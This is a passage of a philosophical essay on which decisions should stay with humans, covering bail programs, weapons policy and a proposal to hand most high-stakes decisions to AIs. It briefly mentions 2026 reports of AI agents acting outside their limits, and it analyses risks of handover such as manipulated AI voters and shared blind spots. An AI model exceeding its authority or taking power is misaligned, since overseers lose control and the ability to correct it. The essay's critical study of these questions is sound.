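The transition costs may differ too. Christian Weidemann, another critic whom Clarke cites, thinks the double test can confuse matters because whether the benefits justify those costs may be the question people have to settle. Suppose the judges were slightly better than the program, but training new ones would be expensive. The first county could then sensibly keep its program while the second kept its judges. Bostrom and Ord say that a refusal to go back already takes transition costs into account, but it accounts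 only for the cost of going back, not the cost of the first move. Their example avoids the problem because poisoning the water again would be cheap. Where going back is expensive, a decision to stay doesn't show that the first move was worth making.

Some people would say that the judges should return. Citizens expect a wartime government to give up its emergency powers after the war, even if it used them well, though hardly anyone would put poison back in the water. Someone who wants the judges to replace the bail program is consistent in both counties and passes the test, but has to defend 300 wrongful detentions a year.

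### Woods's reversed default

Woods proposes a practical remedy for bias against machines. People now assume that a human should do a job unless someone makes the case for a machine, and he would reverse that default. A licensing office could issue driver's licences to self-driving cars automatically and make human drivers apply for a non-standard one. Health insurers could pay for robotic care unless there was a compelling medical reason to use a person, and courts could use algorithms for bail decisions unless there was a compelling due process argument against it.

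His model is organ donation, where far more people donate if the system enrols them and lets them opt out than if they have to sign up. But donors decide about their own organs and can leave the register, whereas a defendant can't opt out of the county's default. The comparison therefore shows that defaults are powerful, but not that this one would be fair to the defendant. If people tend to stay with whatever default they are given, reversing it could also replace a bias towards judges with a bias towards programs.

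When the evidence is good, the default shouldn't matter much. Waymo's record would justify its cars under either rule. The default matters most when nobody knows which decider is better, as in emergency triage, where trials of machines are few and doubtful. Woods's rule would put triage patients in the care of unproven software until somebody showed that nurses did better, and the patients would suffer any harm it did in the meantime. Woods says he doesn't want to prefer robots in general, and he accepts that it can make sense to hold them to a higher standard when we lack information about their performance. He also says that an algorithm is the wrong choice if people don't want to be explicit about their goal. These exceptions are reasonable, but they cover much of what courts and hospitals do.

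The proposal would still be useful as an exercise. A legislature could ask each court to write its case for a human decider as if a machine already did the job. Some courts would produce a good argument about appeals or accountability, and others might find that their only reason was tradition.

### Which change is harder to undo?

The strongest reply to the reversal test is that the county can keep its judges this year and still adopt the program next year, but it may not be able to change back if it adopts the program and lets the judges go. Experienced judges retire, young lawyers train for something else, and those who remain get out of practice. The county may also become dependent on the company that supplies the program. Woods considers this a good reason for wariness, because widespread use can give an algorithm's owner too much power with too little accountability. A small step towards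 machines can therefore be unwise even if the curve slopes upwards at that point.

This reply doesn't require much doubt about the program. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that it works and prevents 300 wrongful detentions a year, and a 10 percent chance that it has a hidden flaw and would wrongly jail 1,000 more people a year than the judges do. A two-year trial in a few courtrooms would reveal the flaw. Waiting for the trial means giving up the program's benefits in the meantime, at an expected cost of 0.9 × 300 × 2, or 540 wrongful detentions. The risk of adopting it everywhere at once depends on how long a flawed program would stay in use:

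expected loss = 0.1 × 1,000 × years until the judges are back

If the judges could be back within a year, the expected loss is 100, and the county should adopt the program immediately. If rebuilding the bench takes the total to ten years, the expected loss is 1,000, and the county should run the trial first. The two options are equally good if the total is 5.4 years.

Woods would point out that machines are easier to correct than people. He says someone can modify a robot judge that performs badly, but not a human one. That is true, and an American federal judge serves for life. But repairs can be slow, as they were with the British liver score, and being able to repair a program is different from being able to do without one. Kentucky's judges easily drifted back to their old habits after the state introduced its risk score, but they had never left the bench.

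The Kentucky example suggests a way to get most of the program's benefit while keeping the ability to go back. The county could keep a few judges in practice by giving them one bail case in ten, which would cause about 30 extra wrongful detentions a year. Suppose this let the county replace a flawed program in one year instead of ten. Each time a serious flaw appeared, the county would avoid nine years of harm, or 9,000 wrongful detentions. On average, the arrangement would prevent more wrongful detentions than it caused if the chance of such a flaw were more than about 1 in 300 each year. Comparing the judges' cases with the program's might also reveal the flaw sooner. So for a single court, the difficulty of going back justifies a trial of the program and a reserve of working judges, but not a human decision in every case.

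The calculation gets harder when one handover leads to another. Bostrom and Ord imagine a series of poisonings, each followed by a therapy that nobody later wants to reverse, and ask at which point anyone would object. In the county, shortages might hit the parole board next and then the sentencing courts, and each time people might reasonably keep the program. Eventually there might be nobody left who could tell whether the programs were deciding well, and this danger grows as more of society hands over its decisions. Someone could approve of every early step and still object to the one that led to this. To oppose the first step on those grounds, Bostrom and Ord would require her to show that it makes the later ones more likely and that the later ones would be bad. The first of these would be hard to show for a bail program with working judges in reserve.

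### Who has to prove what

Nordmann thinks the test puts the burden of proof on the wrong people. Those who want society to act on global warming have to produce evidence that it is a threat, and he thinks those who want society to prepare for enhanced humans should have to do the same. He compares Bostrom and Ord to creationists who demand that biologists prove their theory beyond doubt. Clarke thinks the comparison fails because creationists are evading overwhelming evidence for evolution, and there is no comparable evidence against enhancement for Bostrom and Ord to evade. Applied to machine deciders, Nordmann's complaint is stronger where there is little evidence of how the machines perform. People who want driverless cars on city streets can cite crash records covering millions of miles, but people who want machines to sentence offenders have no such record, and until they do, defenders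 of human judges have little reason to justify their position.

Clarke also argues that the burden needs a clearer description and that Bostrom and Ord overlook one way of meeting it. Someone who can't meet it may still be right, since a person can favour human judges purely out of habit when they are in fact the better choice. Failing the test is a reason to trust that person's opinion less, but the county would still need error rates to know which court to have. *Burden of Proof in Bioethics*, which criticises arguments of this kind in debates about organ sales and human enhancement, concludes that the burden ultimately falls on decision-makers to choose the policy with the best reasons behind it. A county board can't meet that burden by pointing out that its critics failed to prove their case.

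The board might also be biased in the other direction. Hofmann (2020), in *Progress bias versus status quo bias in the ethics of emerging science*, argues that unwarranted optimism about technology may be as strong as attachment to the present. Imagining a different history can expose both biases. Suppose programs had always decided bail, and a reformer proposed replacing them with people. These people would disagree with one another about similar cases and would wrongly jail 300 more defendants a year, but they could be made to explain their decisions in public and could be jailed for breaking the law. A board member who would vote for the reform has a reason for wanting human judges that doesn't depend on being used to them. A member who would reject it should ask why she isn't proposing the program now.

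## Can anyone state a principled boundary between reserved and delegable decisions?

A county board with a good reason for reserving bail decisions for judges still has to say which other decisions that reason covers. Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the 1960s chatbot ELIZA, was one of the first to try to draw this line. Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a summary of his 1976 book of the same name, says he distinguished deciding from choosing. Deciding is calculation that people can program, while choosing takes judgment, which can draw on emotion. He thought computers should never make important decisions, because they would always lack compassion and wisdom.

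Weizenbaum stated the boundary in a weak form and a strong one. The New Republic's *Does It Hold Up?* quotes him as writing that, since nobody could yet make computers wise, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom". The word "now" makes this limit temporary, since it would end if machines became wise. *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (Front Porch Republic, 2025) quotes him as arguing that some acts of thought are for humans only, "however intelligent machines may be made to be". Only this stronger claim reserves decisions for humans permanently, and it needs a reason that would still hold if machines became wise.

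The philosopher James Moor looked for a principled reason to reserve some decisions for humans and didn't find one. *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (Moor, 1979) quotes Weizenbaum's view that a computer might reach correct decisions as a judge or psychiatrist, but always on a basis no human should accept, because computers are outsiders to human life. Moor replied that outsiders may lack information and still be competent. A foreign doctor, for example, may treat a village's illnesses better than anyone who grew up there. He also described MYCIN, an early medical program that used more than 200 rules to recommend antibiotics and could explain its advice. Experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75 percent of cases.

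Explanations mattered to Moor because some decisions leave no clear record of success. Nobody can count a professor's correct grades the way they can count a racing tipster's winners, so anyone who doubts the grades has to read her reasons for them. Moor thought people could also assess a computer judge by its reasons. This test has become weaker since 1979, because MYCIN's explanations came from the rules it had used, whereas a language model can write a persuasive justification that has little to do with how it reached its answer.

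Moor also rejected three simple rules, under which computers would never make decisions that humans want to make, that humans make better, or that humans can't override. For each rule, he found cases where breaking it would do more good. For example, if people who overrode their cars' driving crashed far more often, it could be right to remove the override. He would let computers decide wherever that served people's goals, except that they should never decide people's basic goals and values, or the priorities among them. People judge every other decision by those goals, and a computer that could change them might put its own welfare above people's.

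Moor thought this exception would leave computers plenty to decide, since people rarely change their basic goals. But the exception also covers priorities among those goals, and many moral decisions set such priorities. Keeping people safe and keeping them out of jail are both basic goals, and every bail decision ranks one above the other. Moor's exception therefore reserves either almost nothing for humans or most of what courts do, depending on how broadly "priorities" is read.

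*Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (Blog of the APA, 2023) reproduces a slide from a 1979 IBM presentation that called for a much wider ban. It stated that computers must never make management decisions because nobody can hold a computer accountable. Taken literally, this rule would stop a program from reordering printer paper. Moor agreed that nobody can sue a computer, but concluded that people must keep checking whether it is competent and why they are using it.

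### Seven possible lines

A boundary is too wide if it reserves decisions that hardly anyone wants to take back from machines, and too narrow if it omits decisions that defenders of human control care about reserving. If it puts nearly every decision on the same side, it barely separates reserved decisions from delegable ones.

| Reserve decisions that | Supporting case | Counterexample | Where the line falls |
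|---|---|---|---|
| Are moral and not technical | Weighing mercy against public safety | Matching kidney donors, which software already does | Too wide |
| Have high stakes | Launching a nuclear weapon | A car braking for a child | Too wide |
| Are irreversible | Executing a prisoner | Refusing a heating grant in January, since money in May won't warm anyone in January | Nowhere |
| Have a legal effect on a person | Ending someone's housing assistance | An automatic speeding fine (needn't be reserved); emergency triage (has no legal effect) | Too wide and too narrow |
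| Are hard and not routine | A case unlike any the court has seen | Finding the best kidney matches among thousands of patients (hard); an ordinary life sentence (routine) | Too wide and too narrow |
| Belong to a relationship of care or trust | Telling a patient that she is dying | Chatbot therapy that users find easier; bail, which a stranger decides | Too wide and too narrow |
| Set values and don't just apply them | Choosing between need and benefit for livers | Deciding how many years of benefit count | About right, but blurred |

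The best case for separating moral decisions from technical ones is that machines lack something every moral decision requires. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers* argues that a computer without consciousness can't grasp why killing or torture is wrong. On this view, its decisions differ in kind from a person's, even if they are no worse. If so, the argument applies to kidney matching as much as to bail, because both can change the course of someone's life. Anyone who wants to reserve only bail decisions for humans must therefore identify another difference between the two.

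Technical decisions can also have moral consequences. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) mentions that in 2018 Flint, Michigan, dropped a highly effective program for finding defective water pipes because of community pressure, and the people who took over found far fewer of them. Whether a pipe is defective is a question of fact, but where a city digs first determines which families wait longest for safe water.

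Fixing one proposed boundary often turns it into a different one. Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions that have legal effects and those that affect a person to a similar degree. The second category can include triage, which a test of legal effects alone would leave out, but only by making the boundary depend on how high the stakes are.

Relationships of care seem natural to reserve for humans, and Weizenbaum used psychiatrists as one of his examples. But a rule that reserved all care for humans would deny some people the care they seem to want from a program. Huq reports that between one and two million people used an online therapy program called Woebot, and that users found it easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged. That doesn't show it helped them as much as a therapist would.

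### Setting values and applying them

The line between setting values and applying them is the strongest candidate, because it would let people keep control of their priorities while machines did most of the work of applying them. In the British liver scheme, a committee chose to prioritize benefit over need, and a program ranks the patients. The line also makes it harder for people to blame a machine for their own decisions. Moor imagines a company announcing that a computer has decided on a 20 percent layoff, when managers chose the layoff and the criterion and the computer only worked out which fifth of the staff had the least seniority.

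The main objection is that applying a value often settles what it means. Suppose a law allows early release from prison on "compassionate grounds", and a program handles the applications. A man with three months to live is an easy case. The next applicants are a woman with dementia who no longer knows why she is in prison and a father whose daughter is dying. The legislators never considered either situation. If the program releases the woman and refuses the father, it has decided that compassion covers a prisoner's own suffering but not his family's.

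The liver score's five-year limit settled the meaning of "benefit" in a similar way, because it left out a young patient's later decades.

How a value applies to particular cases can be decided before a system is used or during its use. Huq points out that designers have to specify a prediction program's goals fully before anyone can use it. Engineers therefore decide in advance how the value applies, as they did with the five-year limit. A language model told to release prisoners on compassionate grounds can start work without that specification and decide case by case what counts as compassionate grounds.

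Johnson (2025) makes this kind of objection to Moor in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*. She argues that people can't keep computers from choosing values, because values are intertwined with how computers make decisions. In *The sociotechnical entanglement of AI and values*, Johnson and Verdicchio (2024) also deny that people can embed values in AI. If they are right, a committee can't settle the moral questions just by writing down its values and giving them to a machine.

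This rules out a sharp line, but rules still differ in how much interpretation they require. A program that pays $60 to every household below a fixed income leaves officials almost nothing to interpret, while one that pays on "compassionate grounds" leaves them a great deal. Officials could measure the difference by separately judging the same sample of cases. Where they accept the rule and agree on the facts but disagree about the outcome, the rule hasn't settled the question.

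That test would reserve much of sentencing, since the Second Circuit's judges often disagreed even about whether to send someone to prison. But disagreement can come from a judge's mood as well as from an open question of value, and officials who agree may share a prejudice. The test would also keep humans deciding the cases in which they are least consistent, and inconsistency was the critics' original complaint.

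People could instead settle each new question once. When the program reached the case of the woman with dementia, it would refer it to a panel. The panel would publish its answer and reasons, and the program would apply that answer to later cases like hers. Courts already do something similar. Huq notes that applying a standard to hundreds or thousands of cases can produce more specific rules within it. The program might fail to detect that a question was new, and refuse the father's application as if it were an ordinary one. The panel could catch some of these mistakes by checking a random sample of refusals.

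Under this arrangement, people would decide what the law means but not what happens to each prisoner. This boundary therefore can't justify a rule that every defendant must have a human judge. Such a rule would need a different argument, such as Susienka's claim that judges owe defendants recognition.

### Huq's search for a justification

Huq asks what could justify a right to a human decision when a government uses machine learning to give people benefits or impose burdens on them. Since people design every such program, he takes the right to mean human judgment after the machine has reached its result. He considers four possible justifications: accuracy, the interests of the person affected, the way a state ought to decide, and wider effects on society.

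He thinks machines are usually more accurate than humans on tasks that both can do. He cites studies in which probation officers made risk predictions worse by overriding them.

The person affected may want to take part in the decision, and Huq considers whether taking part protects her dignity. He objects that a hurried official who dislikes her may humiliate her more than a program would. She may also hope for mercy, but he doesn't see how anyone can have a right to it, since mercy is discretionary.

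The strongest argument for letting someone appeal to a human is that she may know something the machine doesn't. Catherine Taylor, whom an automated background check flagged by mistake, needed someone to hear that the check was wrong. Huq answers that appeals would also attract people the machine had correctly refused, whom he calls "Elizabeth Taylors". He expects wealth and education to be better predictors of who appeals than the merits of their cases.

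Suppose a program refuses 1,000 applicants for housing aid, 50 of them wrongly. Half of those 50 appeal, and so do 200 of the 950 who were correctly refused. The reviewer grants 20 of the justified appeals and 30 of the unjustified ones, so appeals correct 20 errors and create 30. This supports Huq if all errors count equally. But if leaving a qualified person without housing aid is twice as bad as helping someone who doesn't qualify, the appeals remove 40 units of harm and add 30. A right to appeal can therefore be worthwhile even if it increases the number of errors.

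Others argue that the state owes people reasons and individual attention. Huq points out that governments often act without giving reasons, as when the Supreme Court declines to hear a case. For individual attention, he borrows the example of a laptop that shows a blue screen 90% of the time. Someone who knows this can reasonably bet that the screen is blue now, but looking at it would give her a different kind of evidence, because her belief would then change if the screen did. Punishing people based on such odds wouldn't deter crime, because the odds would be the same whether or not a particular person had committed one.

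Huq replies that deterrence is the state's concern rather than the defendant's, and that most government programs make predictions instead of establishing guilt. The first reply is too quick, because an innocent person has good reason to want a verdict that depends on what he did. But that is an argument for using the right kind of evidence, and it doesn't settle who should weigh that evidence.

Huq worries more about the wider effects. Human decisions can slow a state that could otherwise act cheaply against many people, and they can let the law develop as circumstances change. Machine learning may also give more power to organisations that already hold the most data. But he doubts that scattered individuals could restrain these organisations by asking for human decisions one case at a time, and he thinks legislators should tackle concentrated power directly.

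He tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". At a minimum, the program shouldn't rely on flawed training data and should meet common industry standards. Courts would also enforce due process, privacy and equality. Industry standards could be lax, though, since health systems widely used the software that predicted patients' costs instead of their illnesses.

Huq still rules out machines where there is nothing measurable to predict and where a decision involves ethical judgment. His grounds for excluding ethical decisions are technical. In 2020 he saw no reason to think that machine learning could make them well in the foreseeable future, so in his view they could be delegated if machines became good at them. He also considers the predictions made in bail cases suitable for machines, which leaves someone else to decide how much risk justifies jail. So he, too, relies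 on separating the choice of values from their application.

### A line for weapons

Governments have had to draw this line in practice for autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09 of the US Department of Defense requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026) quotes a 2018 government paper explaining that "appropriate" is flexible because no fixed level of judgment suits every context. The Pentagon kept the phrase when it reissued the directive in 2023, as the think tank CNAS (2023) noted.

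There is a good reason to vary how much human judgment is required. A ship's crew may have seconds to stop an incoming missile, while officers planning a strike on a house may have days. If the same level were required of both, either the crew would respond too late to save the ship or the officers could order the strike without enough care.

But the Pentagon interprets the limit meant to restrain it. Its targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, envisions a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report. A Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Officials could call either arrangement "appropriate", so the human's part could shrink without a change to the directive's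 wording. In June a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*.

NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that a Senate defence bill, which had not yet reached the floor, would forbid the military to let AI decide whether to use a nuclear weapon. For planning other attacks, the bill would require "appropriate levels of human judgment", without defining them. A flat ban is easier to write for nuclear weapons because it covers one very rare kind of decision and few people defend delegating it.

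Directive 3000.09 also leaves out mines and cyber operations. A mine kills whoever sets it off without anyone approving the attack, so a critic could call excluding mines arbitrary. One answer is that mines have their own protocol under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The exclusion of cyber operations is harder to explain, since a program that cut off a hospital's electricity could kill patients. Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

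The parties to the UN convention have tried to agree on rules for autonomous weapons. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that their Geneva conference ended on 21 November 2026 with a two-year mandate for experts to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The conference did not authorise negotiations on a binding treaty. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, says that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one of them can block new rules.

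The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, proposes a more definite boundary. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. The worry about unpredictability is understandable, because the operator may not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when or where, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. The reason for distinguishing people from objects is less clear. A weapon that destroys a tank usually kills its crew, who have as much dignity as soldiers on foot. Perhaps the reason is that sensors can recognise a tank more reliably than they can tell a soldier from a farmer carrying a spade. But then the case for banning weapons that target people would weaken as sensors improved.

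Huq suggests a reason for human control that doesn't depend on accuracy. If requiring a person to take part led a country to carry out fewer drone strikes, without seriously harming its war effort, there might be an obligation to keep the requirement. Killing could become more common if it were cheap and effortless, even if each strike were more precise.

### Vague lines and arbitrary lines

The word "appropriate" is vague, but a vague line needn't be arbitrary. A line is vague when people can't tell which side some cases fall on, and arbitrary when no relevant difference explains why the two sides are treated differently. In Britain, a program allocates some donated livers and doctors allocate others. The line between the two groups is sharp, but it is hard to find a moral reason for it. "Serious harm" is vague but not arbitrary, because a broken neck clearly matters more than a bruise.

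Small differences between cases can add up to a large one, and critics of a boundary between reserved and delegable decisions sometimes overlook this. They argue that if a program may impose a $100 fine, it may also impose one of $101, and so on up to $1 million. The same reasoning would show that a baby is an adult, since no single day turns one into the other.

When no principle fixes an exact boundary, the law often picks a convenient point. Nobody can show that a speed limit should be 50 miles an hour and not 49, but there are good reasons for it not to be 150. A legislature could likewise require a human judge to decide any prison term longer than a year. The one-year threshold would be a convention, but the reason for having a threshold would be that long sentences do more harm than short ones.

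The comparison with ages of majority works less well. Everyone who lives long enough crosses the age line, so it treats people much the same over a lifetime, but a defendant facing eleven months can't get a judge by waiting. If judges make more mistakes than the program, people just above the line face a higher risk of a mistaken decision than those just below it. A legislature choosing such a line should check how much it harms the people near it, and move it if the harm is great.

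Some lines work better as standards than as numbers. Huq contrasts a speed limit with an instruction to drive reasonably, which can cover circumstances that nobody listed in advance. A court can settle disagreements between a driver and the police about what is reasonable, but a vague requirement of human judgment is far less useful if the agency it restrains is the only one interpreting it.

A list of reserved decisions also needn't rest on a single principle. Hardly anyone calls the list of prescription medicines arbitrary, even though some are on it because they are addictive, others because a wrong dose can kill, and antibiotics because overuse breeds resistance. A society might likewise reserve criminal verdicts for humans because citizens should judge one another, and nuclear launches because nobody can safely learn from a mistake.

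A reason for reserving one decision for humans has to count wherever it applies. If humans should decide criminal trials because citizens should judge one another, the same reason favors human judgment in parking disputes. A defender can answer that the reason is weaker there and doesn't justify the expense. But if she finds such an answer for every inconvenient case and never changes her list of reserved decisions, critics can fairly suspect that she chose the list first and the reasons afterwards.

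A fair procedure can settle a question that good arguments leave open. If they support limits anywhere between six months and two years, a legislature may pick one year by a vote. The people harmed by the limit should have a say, including former defendants. The procedure also affects the result. In Geneva, decisions needed consensus, so disagreement left countries without a dedicated treaty, which suited those that didn't want one. And a vote can't create a relevant difference between cases that have none. If Parliament voted to keep the two ways of allocating livers, patients would still be owed an explanation.

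### When is a machine good enough?

Critics have to draw a line too, because they must say when a machine is good enough to take over. Sparrow and Howard, for instance, consider whether a driverless car should be safer than the average driver, most drivers or the best one.

Even a critic who wants the machine to be only slightly better must decide how much proof to require. Suppose the county tests its bail program on 500 cases, compares it with judges deciding 500 similar ones, and can somehow check every decision. The judges make 40 mistakes and the program makes 25, a difference of 3 percentage points. The 90 percent confidence interval for that difference is about 0.4 to 5.6 points, and the 95 percent interval is from just below zero to about 6. The county would therefore adopt the program if it required 90 percent confidence but keep its judges if it required 95 percent. If the true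 gap is 3 points, choosing the 95 percent convention over the 90 percent one means that 300 more people go to jail wrongly each year.

Critics can't dismiss a boundary just because its exact position is conventional, but more evidence would help them more than it would help defenders. Almost everyone agrees that errors matter, and a larger trial would narrow critics' uncertainty, even if people still disagree about which errors to count. Defenders can't use more evidence to decide whether high stakes, legal effects or relationships of trust should mark the boundary.

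But several critics also reserve some decisions for humans for reasons that testing accuracy wouldn't settle. Moor held that people should choose basic goals however competent computers became. Coglianese defends a right to the better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it, but concedes that machines may do worse on fundamental value choices. Critics who accept an exception like Moor's can't object in principle to drawing a boundary. Like defenders, they have to explain why a particular decision falls on one side of it.

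## Does the argument extend to handing most high-stakes decisions to AI?

Moor would let computers decide almost anything except people's basic goals. Bentham's Bulldog (2026) drops even that exception in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*. He is a philosophy blogger who wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research group that studies how the world should prepare for advanced AI. He wants AIs eventually to make most high-stakes decisions, including what humanity should do with the resources of space. He calls AIs "morally reflective" if they think carefully about moral questions and change their priorities when they find a better argument.

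His main reason is that AIs could become far more virtuous than people. Evolution shaped humans to reproduce, whereas developers can try to make an AI compassionate and honest. He thinks AIs are already friendlier and more reflective than people. He suspects he would prefer the decisions of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to those of most presidents, though he doesn't think Claude is coherent enough for the job yet. He also expects AIs to become much more intelligent than people, which would help with problems such as stopping a small group from threatening a civilisation. And if technology advances very quickly, some decisions may have to be made faster than any human can think.

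He compares three possible futures. In the best, someone uses the world's resources according to the right values. In the second, people follow a compromise between reasonable moral views, and in the third, they muddle along much as they do now. He guesses that the compromise is worth less than a tenth of the best future, and muddling along less than a tenth of the compromise. If the best future scores 100 points, human control therefore scores less than 1. A handover with a 2 percent chance of the best future and a 98 percent chance of a worthless one would have an expected score of 2, which is higher than the score for human control.

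Bentham's Bulldog doesn't recommend such a reckless handover, but his guesses support it unless failure could have negative value. It could, because an AI with bad values might create enormous suffering. If failures averaged minus 2 points, the same gamble would score only 0.04. The argument therefore depends heavily on how likely a handover is to fail and how bad the failure would be.

### Six conditions

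He would hand over most critical decisions only to AIs that meet six conditions.

- **Alignment:** there is strong evidence that the AIs aren't secretly pursuing goals of their own. It could come from consistently good behaviour when they have a chance to misbehave, or from studying their inner workings.
- **Philosophical ability:** the AIs want to find moral truths, and philosophers might judge them better at philosophy than the best humans.
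- **No lock-in:** the AIs will change their values when they have good reason to.
- **Coherence:** their preferences are stable and change only for good reasons.
- **Intelligence:** they are far better than people at the decisions they take over.
- **Testing:** they have already made good low-stakes decisions, for example by running a company. There is also a period when people make high-stakes decisions with AI advice.

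These conditions protect the proposal from many objections to present-day systems, which he agrees aren't ready. In 2026 several developers reported that their AI agents had acted outside the limits set for them. These reports don't refute a proposal about future AIs, but they weaken his claim that AIs already behave better than people, which rests largely on how AIs answer questions. A model can write thoughtfully about honesty and still ignore a restriction when it has tools and a task to finish. His plan also relies on AIs staying within their authority until people extend it. Even an agent that exceeded its authority with good intentions would be unsuitable, because nobody could count on it to return power when asked.

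Philosophical ability is probably the hardest condition to check. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog puts the odds at "maybe 60%" that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions. He ranks current models below doctoral students in philosophy but above most undergraduates. In one of his plans, philosophers grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning until some AIs are better than the philosophers, then those AIs grade the next generation, and so on. He thinks this could work because recognising good philosophy is easier than producing it.

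But errors could build up along the ladder. If each round had a 90 percent chance of favouring better reasoning over reasoning that merely persuades the graders, the chance of ten good rounds in a row would be about 35 percent (0.9¹⁰). Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed the author for Forethought's podcast, also doubts that AIs can grade one another well enough. Another plan, from the researcher Carl Shulman, is to train AIs to reason in different ways and see which do best on questions with checkable answers, such as forecasts. People would then trust those AIs on moral questions. Bentham's Bulldog admits that this could fail if moral knowledge depends on starting with the right intuitions.

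A reader commenting on Forethought's newsletter points to a tension between the conditions, asking why an AI aligned with human values would endorse true morality if it differs greatly from what humans value. Bentham's Bulldog can answer that his alignment condition rules out hidden motives and allows open disagreement. But suppose an AI announced that people should spend half the world's income on helping wild animals. People who disagreed would have trouble telling whether this was a moral discovery or a fault in the AI.

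### Votes for digital minds

If AIs made most of the important decisions, humans would lose much of their political power. Bentham's Bulldog replies that refusing a handover could disenfranchise far more beings. He expects almost all future minds to be digital, and he cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that digital minds could outnumber humans by a quadrillion to one. If they could vote, they would make nearly all decisions under ordinary majority rule. He thinks this would fit the liberal tradition, because it would extend rights to beings whose welfare matters.

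This reply assumes that digital minds would have welfare, but nobody knows whether they would. Even if they did, they might not need to govern. Bentham's Bulldog points out that few people object to denying children the vote. If children can be safe without a vote, human legislators could protect digital minds by law and keep control. He doubts, with good reason, that legislators would do this, given how humans have treated foreigners and animals. His argument then depends on humans being indifferent to digital minds, as well as on the principle that everyone affected should have a vote.

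Digital voters would also be easy to manufacture. In a country with 10 million human voters, a company that ran 11 million copies of its own model would have a majority. A reader commenting on Forethought's newsletter objects that powerful people would do this. Bentham's Bulldog answers that AIs under the sway of giant corporations presumably wouldn't be virtuous, so they wouldn't qualify for a handover. The reader replies that a company could make them virtuous, wait until they had power and then rewrite them. That seems right, since we would learn little about who could change an AI after the handover by testing its character beforehand.

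Bentham's Bulldog also proposes a deal in which humans would keep the solar system and a large share of other resources, while AIs decided how to use the rest of the universe. Many people might accept this, since few plan to use distant galaxies. But someone would need to enforce the deal if the AIs changed their minds, and his other conditions require AIs that are willing to do so.

Finally, he replies that democratic participation may matter only because it leads to good decisions. People already hand power to elected representatives, he says, and handing it to wise AIs could be better still. Another reader adds that most people already have almost no political power and might lead freer lives under a benevolent AI ruler. But voters can dismiss their representatives, and self-government depends on that ability.

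### When everyone makes the same mistake

Bentham's Bulldog suggests that governments could require the leading companies' models to agree on a plan, to prevent any one company from seizing power through its AI. This works only if the models make different mistakes. Shared mistakes also make handing over many decisions riskier than handing over one.

Suppose doctors at each of 1,000 hospitals must decide whether an unfamiliar fever is dangerous, and each hospital independently has a 5 percent chance of being wrong. About 50 hospitals will be wrong, and the chance that 100 or more will be wrong is less than one in a billion. The chance that all of them will be wrong is 0.05¹⁰⁰⁰, which is effectively zero.

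Now suppose every hospital relies on the same program, which has only a 2 percent chance of misjudging the fever. The average number of hospitals in error falls from 50 to 20. But there is now a 2 percent chance that all 1,000 hospitals are wrong together, and a 98 percent chance that none are.

If the harm from errors just added up, the program would be the better choice. But when 50 hospitals are wrong, the other 950 can warn them and treat their patients, which is impossible when all 1,000 are wrong. If each separate error does one unit of harm, the doctors' errors do 50 units on average. The program is better only if an error at every hospital at once does less than 50 ÷ 0.02, or 2,500 units, which is two and a half times the harm of 1,000 separate errors. An epidemic that no hospital recognised could easily do more than that. If a similar question came up every year, the chance of at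 least one total failure within 35 years would be 1 − 0.98³⁵, or 51 percent.

The example exaggerates the contrast. Doctors learn from the same textbooks, so they also make some of the same mistakes. And a program that ranks 1,000 different patients will usually scatter its errors among them, as the county's bail program does. It fails everywhere at once only when many decisions depend on the same question. Such failures become more likely as AIs take over more of society's decisions, because some questions come up almost everywhere, such as how much animal suffering matters or how much risk of disaster is acceptable. An AI that got one of these wrong could make the same mistake in farming, medicine and war.

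Requiring several AIs to agree helps less if they share a weakness. Suppose three AIs each misjudge 2 percent of plans. If their errors are independent, all three misjudge about 8 plans in a million (0.02³). If half of each AI's errors come from a flaw they all share, all three misjudge about 1 percent of plans, more than a thousand times as many. One commenter on the essay posted a warning, which they said an AI wrote, that models with similar training data may have the same blind spots. Bentham's Bulldog expects AIs to pick up many human intuitions from the texts they learn from. If some of those intuitions are wrong, AIs could agree because they learned the same error.

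### Lost skills and frozen values

Humans could still correct a shared mistake if they noticed it. But people who rely on a machine can lose the skill to check it, and Kenward and Sinclair (2021) warn in *Machine morality, moral progress, and the looming environmental disaster* that people can lose the motivation too.

A county can easily keep a few bail judges in practice. After a general handover, a country would also need people with recent experience of setting interest rates, commanding armies and writing laws, which they could get only by making some of those decisions themselves. Bentham's Bulldog wants an early handover to be reversible through a legal process like a constitutional convention. But the delegates would have to know that something had gone wrong, and they might have to learn that from the AIs they were considering removing.

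Kenward and Sinclair worry even more about moral progress. People trust machines that share their opinions, so companies have a reason to build today's opinions into their machines. Someone with a moral question may then consult a machine when she might otherwise have listened to a reformer. Rules can also outlive the attitudes behind them. English employment law still contains rules from a time when the law treated employees as their employers' servants, partly because later laws built on those rules.

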